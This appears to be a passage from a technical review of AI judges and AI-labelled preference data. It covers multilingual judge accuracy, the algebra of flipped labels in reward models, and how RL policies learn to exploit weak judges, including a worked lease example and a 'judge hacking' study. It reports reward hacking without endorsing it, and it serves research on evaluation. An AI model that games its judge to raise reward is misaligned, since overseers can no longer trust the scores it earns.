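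GPT-6.1 correctly predicted native speakers' preferences 72.0% of the time, slightly less often than Jev (74.6%) and Qwen (74.7%). It scored 75% in Swahili, 70% in American English, 60% in German and 56% in Swedish, so it was not obviously worse in languages with less data. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 110 pairs per variety on average and individual ratings are noisy. The scoring also treated GPT-6.1 differently, giving it half a point whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers. Still, a judge can evidently be nearly perfect on translated exam questions but mediocre at predicting what native speakers prefer.

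Native experts don't always agree either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared marks for essays from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave one essay 1, 7 and 8, while three AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The strictest examiner gave minimal credit because the essay left out Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. All three AI judges identified the same omission but penalized it less, and the other two examiners were more lenient than any of the models. The disagreement was about standards, since the AI judges had not misread the Thai or missed the law. When expert marks differ this much, it is hard to say which judge was wrong.

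### How researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews how researchers use AI judges. It found 650 papers that mentioned them in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Only 33 of those papers used AI judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings.

Of those 33 papers, 19 included at least one low-resource language, but such languages made up at least half of the total in only eight. Six of the eight concentrated on South Asia. The papers included only three languages from sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba) and none from the Pacific Islands or the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

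Twenty-three papers compared the judge with human or gold labels in at least one language, but sometimes that was just the most convenient language. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, and compared it with human ratings only in English. Two more papers checked only whether the judge was consistent. The other eight reported no check, and three of those used the judge in low-resource languages, including one that had three models score answers in Yoruba without any human evaluation.

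The review excludes papers that use models to label training data, but developers who label data this way face the same difficulty. They are least likely to have native speakers to check the labels in the languages where those checks are most needed.

### Changing the prompt

Rewording the judge's instructions is the easiest fix to try. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared nine prompting strategies, including step-by-step reasoning, scored example answers, and giving the judge a role. They tested four open-weight judges in 27 languages, 18 of them in the lowest of four resource groups. The tasks were translation, summarisation, question answering and mathematics. The judges gave about 1.07 million scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of the answers they scored were human-written references.

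The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of strategy only 1.2%. The interaction between them explained another 5.6%, as a strategy could raise one judge's scores and lower another's. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3 27B's scores by an average of 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's scores fell by 1.20 points in Swahili, 1.56 in Hausa and 2.16 in Yoruba.

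The answers had not changed, so these are clear cases of a judge applying different standards. Some of the effect may come from poor translations of the instructions, since native speakers had checked only some of them. When Liu and colleagues translated the instructions for Jev, balanced accuracy barely changed, going from 89.4% to 89.2%. English instructions are cheaper and seem a reasonable default until someone has tested translated ones on the judge in question. In *PRIMEAPE*, the strongest judges were also the least sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

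Average translation scores in the study varied by 1.60 points between low-resource languages and by only 0.13 between high-resource ones. The larger spread mostly reflects differences in translation quality rather than in the annotator's skill. One of the datasets contained real machine translations, which are better in some languages than in others, and without it the share of variation associated with language fell from 32.5% to 3.0%.

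### Translating into English first

If a judge works best in English, a developer can translate the question and both answers into English before asking for a verdict. This should help when the judge reads the original badly and a good translator is available. If the judge translates the text itself, it may misread the original in the same ways.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested several judging strategies, including translating the text into English first, and compared the scores with human ones. On machine translations involving African languages, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.27 when the judges translated first. It was 0.37 when they read the original text with English instructions, and 0.40 when the prompt gave them a role. Translating first also had the lowest correlation of all the strategies when the researchers included two English datasets.

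However, this test was unfavourable to the method because the judges were rating the quality of translations, which depends partly on fluency. Translating a clumsy sentence into English can make it read well. In the lease question, the important difference is whether the expense is $7,875 or $3,000, and translation should preserve that. The method is probably safer for checking facts and figures than for judging style. Developers could also have a judge check correctness in English and fluency in the original, but this doesn't help if the judge can't read the original.

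Translation can also change tone. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how models respond to factual errors, including whether they affirm a user's claim or push back on it. Native speakers sometimes changed the labels after checking them against the original responses, which suggests that machine translation had distorted how firm or agreeable a response seemed. Preference labels often depend on tone, for example when one answer corrects a user politely and the other bluntly.

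### Reusing an English reward model

Another option is to collect good labels in English, train a reward model on them, and hope it works in other languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested this by translating an English benchmark for reward models into 23 languages. The benchmark has about 2,900 preference pairs, and a model scores a point when it prefers the better answer.

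Prompted judges scored about 3% lower on average in the other languages than in English. Trained reward models, and models trained with DPO, dropped by more than 8% on average and over 13% in the worst cases. One reward model based on Qwen 2 7B scored 75% in Spanish but only 61% in Hindi and Greek. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scored between 82% and 85% in every language. So a small reward model trained only on an annotator's English labels may judge poorly in another language even when the annotator judges well in it.

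The losses also varied by task. For the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat and 2.3 on reasoning, perhaps because code and equations look much the same in any language. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 points on chat. Poor translation probably caused some of the drop, since the models scored 1% to 3% higher with a better translator. But native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 94% to 98% of the final labels they checked, so bad labels explain little of the drop, at least in those languages.

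All of these languages have far more training data than Yoruba, let alone Bodo, a language of north-east India. *Relic* (2025) gives an example in which a safety reward model scored unsafe responses to a harmful request in Bodo higher than safe ones. A policy trained on such scores would learn to comply with harmful requests in Bodo, and correct labels in other languages might do little to prevent this because the errors are all in one group of prompts.

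### Evidence from training

There is very little evidence on what such labels do to a trained policy. Gureja and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Lai and colleagues generated answers in several languages, translated them into English, had ChatGPT rank them, and trained a reward model on the rankings for use in reinforcement learning. But Gureja and colleagues note that neither this project nor similar ones examined how well the judge or reward model worked in each language.

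*MENLO* comes closer to the test we want. It trained a policy with rewards from an AI judge, and three other AI judges rated the trained model above the original across all 47 language varieties. Native speakers compared the two models in ten languages and preferred the trained one 55.7% of the time, which is a modest but encouraging improvement. However, all ten were high-resource languages, chosen partly because qualified annotators were available. For the other varieties, the only evidence of improvement comes from other AI judges, which may share the first judge's weaknesses. Nobody seems to have trained a policy on AI labels in a language such as Yoruba and then asked Yoruba speakers whether its answers had improved.

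## How labelling errors pass into the reward model

A judge that misreads Yoruba or doesn't understand leases will put wrong labels into the dataset. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern, so two annotators with the same overall accuracy can produce very different reward models.

### When labels flip at random

Suppose that experts would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. For the two lease answers p is close to 1, while for two decent summaries of a Reddit post it might be 0.6. Now suppose that every label has the same chance e of coming out reversed, whatever the answers contain. The dataset records A as the winner if the experts chose A and the label survived, or if they chose B and the label flipped. The probability of this is

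q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this formula to estimate the flip rate in a set of comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

When e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the experts' favourite is still the favourite in the data. At one half, every q is ½ and the labels carry no information. Above one half, every preference reverses. When errors are equally likely in both directions, 1 − 2e is also Youden's J, which measures how informative a judge's verdicts are.

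The score gaps shrink, though. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap that matches a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). With 20% of labels flipped, the gaps change like this:

| True score gap | p | q | Gap that matches q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 1.38 |

Small reward gaps between answers shrink to about 60% of their true size, and large gaps shrink much more. The better answer gets at most 80% of the labels, however much better it is, so the learned gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

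Because the gaps shrink unevenly, the flipped data no longer fit Bradley-Terry exactly. Take three answers whose true scores are 4, 2 and 0. The labels now imply a gap of 0.99 between the best and the middle answer, 0.99 between the middle and the worst, and 1.32 between the best and the worst. No set of scores can match all three, because the two smaller gaps add up to 1.98, not 1.32. If each pair appears equally often, training settles on a compromise of about 0.79 for each step. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training always arrives at the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones. More data doesn't remove the misfit. In one of the paper's simulations, with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the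 data fitted the model and by 6.6 points when they did not.

The compromise keeps the three answers in the right order, but the algebra only guarantees that the majority verdict on each pair is right. The fitted scores can still rank answers wrongly if the comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs. Suppose W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the dataset compares only W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. If 20% of the labels are flipped, W ends up 1.38 above Z. X ends up 0.99 above Y, and Y ends up 0.99 above Z, so X scores higher than W. This case is contrived, and comparing W with X directly would help, but it shows that random errors don't always cancel out in a reward model.

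### What random errors cost

Even when flips preserve the order of two responses, more labels are needed to detect it. Among n labels on similar pairs, the share that favours A typically differs from q by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Flips multiply the distance between q and ½ by 1 − 2e, so the sampling error must shrink by the same factor for the order to be as clear as before. This requires roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

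| Labels flipped | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The rule works best for close pairs. The multiple is higher for obvious pairs, but they need very few labels to begin with.

Developers can build the flip rate, e, into the loss, as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does by assuming the rate is known, but flipped labels still do harm. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2e. This restores the size of the signal but also magnifies the noise. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates another correction, which gives suspect labels less weight. The relative error with this correction still rose from 0.285 at 20% flips to 0.398 at 30% and 0.612 at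 40%.

Google's largest annotator agreed with the human labels 78% of the time for summaries and 69% for helpfulness. If all the disagreements were random errors, a developer would need about 3.2 times as much data for summaries and 6.9 times as much for helpfulness. AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so a mediocre annotator could still be the cheaper way to get a good reward model.

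But this argument requires the errors to average out, and in a typical dataset they rarely can on any single pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each answer usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model can therefore average out errors only by treating similar answers alike, which is also how it learns any pattern in the errors.

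### Errors concentrated on some prompts

An annotator might understand 70% of the prompts and label the pairs for those prompts correctly 95% of the time. On the other 30%, which include the lease questions, it is right only 40% of the time, a little worse than guessing, because it has some misconceptions and favours tidy answers. Its overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%.

A reward model that learns the majority label in each group will order the answers correctly on the prompts that the annotator understands and wrongly on the rest. It is right on 70% of prompts, so it is less accurate than the annotator, which mislabels 21.5% of the data. If the same number of errors had been spread at random across the whole dataset, the reward model could have recovered every ordering with about three times as much data as it would need with clean labels.

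More data helps in one case and hurts in the other. The table shows the share of orderings that the reward model gets right if it in effect takes a majority vote among several similar pairs from the same group of prompts.

| Similar pairs in each vote | Errors concentrated on 30% of prompts | Same number of errors at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| 25 | 74.6% | 99.9% |
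| 101 | 70.6% | over 99.9% |

Concentrated errors do slightly less harm with three pairs in each vote than with one, because voting corrects the few mistakes on familiar prompts. Beyond three, additional pairs mostly make the reward model get leases wrong more consistently. A developer who checked a random sample of labels against gold labels would measure about 78.5% accuracy in both cases.

To recover the correct orderings, a reward model needs an annotator that is right more than 50% of the time within each group of prompts. If the annotator were right on 55% of the difficult pairs instead of 40%, the model could in principle recover every ordering there too, although by the rule above it would need 100 times as much data as with clean labels. So raising an annotator's accuracy from 45% to 55% on one subject can help more than raising it from 85% to 95% on another.

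Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, put the same point in terms of the loss. They let the error rate ρ(x) depend on the prompt and answer, x, and show that the expected loss for each x is

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the correct label + ρ(x) × loss against the wrong label

Where ρ(x), the chance of a flipped label, is above one half, the wrong label has more weight and training moves the score towards it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also lets this chance vary, in its case with the prompt and both answers, whereas *Provably Robust DPO* assumes a single rate for the whole dataset.

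The two-group example is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the reward model can distinguish the groups. This is easy for Yoruba prompts or questions about leases, which look different from the other prompts. But if the annotator's errors had nothing in common that the reward model could detect, they would act like random noise, and the reward model would apply what it had learned from the 78.5% of labels that are correct to all prompts. A small reward model might also fail to learn a subtle misconception because it can't represent the rule behind it. Most real cases presumably fall between the two columns of the table.

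Accuracy can fall well below 50%, as it often did for Stephan and colleagues' judges when the weaker of two models had the right answer.

### Errors on close pairs

Some uneven errors are harmless. Any annotator finds it harder to choose between two answers of nearly equal quality, and Sun and colleagues model this as

P(correct) = σ(b × score gap)

where the score gap is the true difference in quality, taken as positive, and b measures the annotator's skill. If b is zero, the annotator tosses a coin. If b is 1, it is right 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when the gap is 3.

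This annotator never does worse than chance, and it makes most of its errors on pairs where it matters little which answer wins. Its formula is Bradley-Terry with every score multiplied by b, so its labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlike uniformly flipped labels. The reward model can therefore recover the true order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. Sun and colleagues point out that the order is enough for choosing the best answer.

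The annotator's accuracy then depends on the answers as well as on its skill. If the true scores of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance v, Sun and colleagues calculate that the annotator labels this share of pairs correctly:

| b² × v | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

An annotator that gets 84% of labels right on a varied set of answers will get 67.5% right if the variance falls to a tenth of its original value, with no change in skill. This could easily happen when a developer tests an annotator on answers from several models and then uses it on pairs from a single policy. The drop may do little damage, because an annotator whose accuracy is 67.5% for this reason can still teach a reward model the right order. The annotator with two groups of prompts can't do so, even though it is 78.5% accurate.

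*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers a version of the formula in which b can be negative, so that the annotator chooses the worse answer more reliably as the gap widens. It also notes that reversing the signs of b and every score fits the labels equally well, so one annotator's labels can't show whether the annotator is an expert or consistently wrong. For the same reason, a flip rate can be worked out from the labels only by assuming it is below one half. Settling the question requires information from outside the dataset, such as gold labels.

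For a weak annotator, b probably varies by subject. One of the two lease answers is right and the other is wrong, so they differ clearly in quality, and an accountant would have a large b for them. An annotator that knows nothing about leases has a b near zero, so its choice must depend on something else.

### When the annotator rewards style

A simple way to include that something else is to add a term for style:

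P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × quality gap + c × style gap)

Suppose answer A, which gives the correct expense, leads by 2 points on quality, and answer B leads by 1.5 points on style. Let c, the weight on style, be 1. An annotator whose weight on quality, b, is 1.5 gives A a net lead of 1.5 and picks it 82% of the time. With a b of 0.5, the net lead is −0.5 and the annotator picks A 38% of the time. With a b of zero, it picks A only 18% of the time. All three annotators have the same mild bias towards tidy answers, but the weaker ones have less knowledge to outweigh it, so it can decide which answer they pick.

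This is again a Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score is b × quality + c × style. The labels are consistent with each other and the model fits them perfectly, so the developer can't detect the bias from the fit. Across 1,000 pairs like this one, the annotator whose b is 0.5 favours A 38% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points. With 100,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points but the share stays at 38%, because more data don't reduce the bias.

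The damage may also spread to subjects where the annotator mostly chose answers for their quality, because a reward model that learns to reward tidiness in answers about leases could reward it there too.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters whose condition while labelling affects their judgments. If many raters favour the same wording on the same kind of prompt, the reward model will tend to score that wording higher. In the paper's illustration, the probability of preferring one answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds about 0.12 to the score gap under the Bradley-Terry model. This advantage is small, but a policy can gain it on every answer it writes.

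### Experiments with flipped labels

Several teams have deliberately corrupted preference labels to test how well reward models tolerate the errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of pairs, using four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, the reward models kept between 93% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The worst result was for Llama 2 7B, which kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

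These percentages make the results look a little better than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. If the peak was 70%, then 78.9% of it is 55%, which is barely better than guessing. Most of the models still did well because, consistent with the algebra, few of their predicted probabilities crossed 0.5 as Shen and colleagues flipped more labels. The probabilities did move towards 0.5, so the score gaps narrowed, but the order mostly stayed the same.

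Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF did worse because its labels were noisier to start with. This is plausible, since each independent round of flips multiplies the signal by (1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels flipped. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping another 30% at random would leave 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the signal, the same as flipping 38% of correct labels. Errors in the test labels also lower the measured accuracy, so a perfect reward model would score only 80% if 20% of the test labels were reversed.

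*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tracks accuracy and score gaps separately on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the accuracy of DeBERTa, a small model, stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped. The average score gap shrank much faster, halving at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and 32.6% for the larger Gemma 2 2B. For small gaps, the formula predicts halving at 25%, between the two results. A developer who watched only accuracy would miss most of this change.

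In the same experiment, flipping half the labels left nothing to learn from them, yet the correlation between answer length and the reward model's score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. So even if an annotator labels lease questions at random, the reward model might not be neutral about them, and the longer answer B could still score higher.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, using labels on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, the English benchmark that M-RewardBench is based on.

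| Labels replaced at random | Average RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

Replacing labels with random ones does less damage than flipping them, because a random label is right about half the time. Replacing 25% of labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping 12.5%, and replacing 75% about as much as flipping 37.5%. An accuracy of 0.722 with that much noise is impressive. But individual results are erratic. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 0.804 to 0.619 when the team replaced half the labels, then rose to 0.724 when it replaced three quarters.

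Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, in which labels move by one level on the scale. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the shifts were small random errors that favoured neither answer. Even when every label moved, accuracy was 0.846, no worse than with clean labels. The experiment didn't test shifts in a consistent direction, such as towards the longer answer, so the result isn't evidence that reward models can withstand a biased annotator.

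In the largest of these experiments, from September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They then used each small model to pick the best of many answers to a prompt, and scored that answer with the large model. Its gain over an average answer grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

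Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the original ones. The √(log M) curve still fit the results well. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation, down from 99.2% with the original labels. They suggest that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

Those percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how high it is, so they don't show that the noise did no harm. Compensating for the noise with more data could also be slow, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The noise was also of the mildest kind, because the team drew each noisy label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most of the changes were on close pairs. Having a third of the labels changed this way is a much easier problem than having a third changed because the annotator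 doesn't understand a third of the subjects.

### How many labels in public datasets are wrong?

Developers rarely know the true error rate, so Pan and colleagues tried to estimate it for five widely used datasets. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
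| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 47.77% |

If 47.77% of SHP's labels were random flips, a reward model would need about 500 times as much data as with clean labels. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four of these datasets and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback prompts, which they had relabelled with a strong reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.2%, compared with 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF, supposedly the cleanest dataset, and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. The match between each dataset and the test explains part of this, since PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. Even so, SHP could hardly have done this well if nearly half its labels had been random flips.

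One possible reason for the high figures is that Pan and colleagues treat reward modelling as scoring answers one at a time. A comparison only shows which of two answers is better, so a sensible verdict can favour a poor answer or reject a good one. If they audited the paired datasets by scoring each answer separately, many such verdicts would look like errors.

The low figures are more worrying for anyone who uses AI annotators. A label gets flagged when it is hard to predict from the rest of the data. An annotator that always treats cash paid as the expense is very easy to predict, so its wrong labels would tend not to be flagged. The 6.09% for UltraFeedback therefore suggests that its labels are fairly consistent, but doesn't show how many are correct. Pan and colleagues nonetheless take the low rates as a reason to use UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF as ground truth in their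 own experiments. They acknowledge that their method for filtering out noisy labels may struggle when the noise imitates the patterns of clean data. They have adversaries in mind, but a confidently mistaken annotator would produce the same kind of noise.

### Why random flips are a poor test of incompetence

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which labels to corrupt without looking at the answers, so no feature of a prompt or an answer could predict an error, and the reward model had no false rule to learn. A reward model that still performs well with 30% of its labels flipped at random may still learn the errors of an annotator that is consistently wrong in the same way. A more informative experiment would compare random flips with labels from a weak annotator that has the same error rate.

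A reward model can learn a false rule even when all its labels are correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements, all labelled correctly using the true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. Nearly all the movements in the data approached the mouth from the front, so a spoon that was further back was usually also closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon backwards, and its scores kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

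The reward model ranked 97.6% of the test comparisons correctly, because the test movements also came from the front. A robot trained on its scores succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, scratching an itch, the reward model's test accuracy was 92.8%, but the robot succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% with the true reward.

Tien and colleagues then added several kinds of error to the labels, including random flips at a rate of 10%. Accuracy on test comparisons stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. With two of the other kinds of error, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. This is a reason to be careful even about random flips, because all but one of the language model experiments above measured only how well the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers. The result may not carry over fully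 to language models, though, since the robot tasks used small networks and a handful of measurements such as joint angles, while a reward model built on a large language model has already learned far more from its training about what it scores.

The robot data fit both the right rule and the wrong one, and the reward model learned the wrong one. An incompetent annotator makes this more likely because its labels fit the wrong rule better than the right one. If correct answers to accounting questions also tend to be longer, correct labels fit both a rule that rewards accuracy and a rule that rewards length. When the annotator wrongly prefers the long $3,000 answer to the short $7,875 one, that label fits only the rule that rewards length. If the developer then tests the reward model on held-out labels from the same annotator, the model will score higher for preferring the longer answer.

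## What happens when a policy is trained against a weak judge

A language model trained against a weak judge can find answers that the judge overrates, much as the simulated feeding robot found a movement that its reward model overrated. The language model writes new answers as it trains, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more common, whether they are good or just overrated. An error that is rare in the labelled data can therefore become typical of the policy's answers.

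Suppose a policy answers 40% of lease questions correctly. In 1% of its answers it records the cash paid as the expense, and the other 59% contain other mistakes. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 20% of those with other mistakes, and every answer that confuses cash with expense. The judge is right 79% of the time, and a developer who checked 100 answers would expect to see one that confuses cash with expense.

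Lee and colleagues used an objective of reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^((1 − β) × reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With their β of 0.05, the exponent is 19 times the reward.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Average reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 0.8 | 47% |
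| Ordinary mistake | 59% | 0.2 | under 0.01% |
| Cash recorded as expense | 1% | 1.0 | 53% |

The average reward doubles, from 0.45 to 0.91, while the policy's accuracy rises by only seven points. The judge's accuracy falls from 79% to 38%, although the judge hasn't changed. Real training usually stops before reaching this solution, but many developers use a smaller KL penalty or none. With a small enough penalty, nearly every answer would confuse cash with expense.

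### Youden's J

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a policy can learn from a judge. A judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate if 80% of the answers are correct, yet its verdicts carry no information. Youden's J avoids this problem:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The judge that accepts everything has a J of zero. One that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a negative J accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

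*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how J affects training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely.

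Let T be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, F the share of wrong answers it accepts, and p the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, then on average:

Reward for the group: (1 − p)T + pF = T − pJ
Correct answer, relative to the group: T − (T − pJ) = pJ
Wrong answer, relative to the group: F − (T − pJ) = −(1 − p)J

The difference between the last two lines is J. Subtracting the average has removed the judge's general generosity, and what remains is its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, turns the difference into J/σ. Rad and colleagues then derive how fast the share of wrong answers changes:

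rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every other term on the right is positive as long as the policy writes some correct and some wrong answers, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. When J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. When J is zero, the policy drifts without direction. When J is negative, wrong answers become more common until accuracy collapses. If the policy never writes a correct answer, training can't improve it even with a perfect judge, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

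Rad and colleagues claim that a positive J affects only how fast the policy learns, not where it ends up. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as long as with a perfect judge. This estimate is rough because the judge's errors also change σ, and the paper's equations imply much slower progress near the end. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect judge, where t is training time, but in proportion to 1/t if the judge sometimes rejects correct answers. Reducing that share from 1% to 0.1% with such a judge therefore takes ten times the total training time, instead of about three times.

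Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen 2.5 3B to write Python programs and corrupting the rewards at random. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, gives some of the scores. The policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones. So wrongly accepting answers did slightly more harm at the same J, and with a limited training budget, slower learning also meant a worse policy.

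The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Such random errors only shrink the signal in preference data. The judge in the lease example breaks this assumption because it accepts 20% of one kind of wrong answer and 100% of another. Its J is 0.59 before training. Once the second kind has replaced the first, the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and almost all wrong ones, and its J is −0.2. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change over time, and their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. But it can't predict how the rates will change as the policy learns, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of non-random errors as the largest gap in the field.

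### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They cite controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who planted different errors in an otherwise correct checker of arithmetic answers. With one error, the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another, it stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a third error, which raised the reward only half the time. The damage depended on how much the policy gained from triggering the error and how often it did so by chance at the start of training.

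Policies can tolerate far more random error than this, although not always as much as the theory implies. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen 2.5 7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training on clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. J was 0.4 at that error rate, so in theory the model should only have learned more slowly.

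Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and tested the effects of both random errors and real judges. When they reversed all the test results for a random 30% of groups, the policy's average score late in training fell by only about two points, from 0.89. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30B judge and 0.704 with a 4B judge, compared with 0.900 with the real tests and 0.487 before training.

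The 4B judge therefore did far more damage than the random reversals, although the policy still improved a lot. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once. The two judges also differed both in how often they were wrong and in the kinds of mistakes they made, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked how policies learned to exploit weak judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two policies were Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems before training. The eight judges ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct without writing out any reasoning. The reward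 was based on the probability the judge gave to "Yes" relative to "No". Wang trained each of 12 policy-judge pairings two to four times with GRPO, without a KL penalty.

Before training, Wang set a threshold for each judge at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. The "plateau" measures how far the policy later exploited the judge:

plateau = (F late in training − F at the start) / (1 − F at the start)

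The plateau is the fraction of the gap between the judge's initial false positive rate and 100% that training closed. When the 0.5B policy trained against Qwen 2.5 3B, the judge's false positive rate rose from 27% to 86%, which gives a plateau of about 0.8. The table orders the pairings by the judge's AUROC before training, a measure of how well it distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUROC | Policy's accuracy, start to step 150 | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Plateau |
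|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 0.37 |
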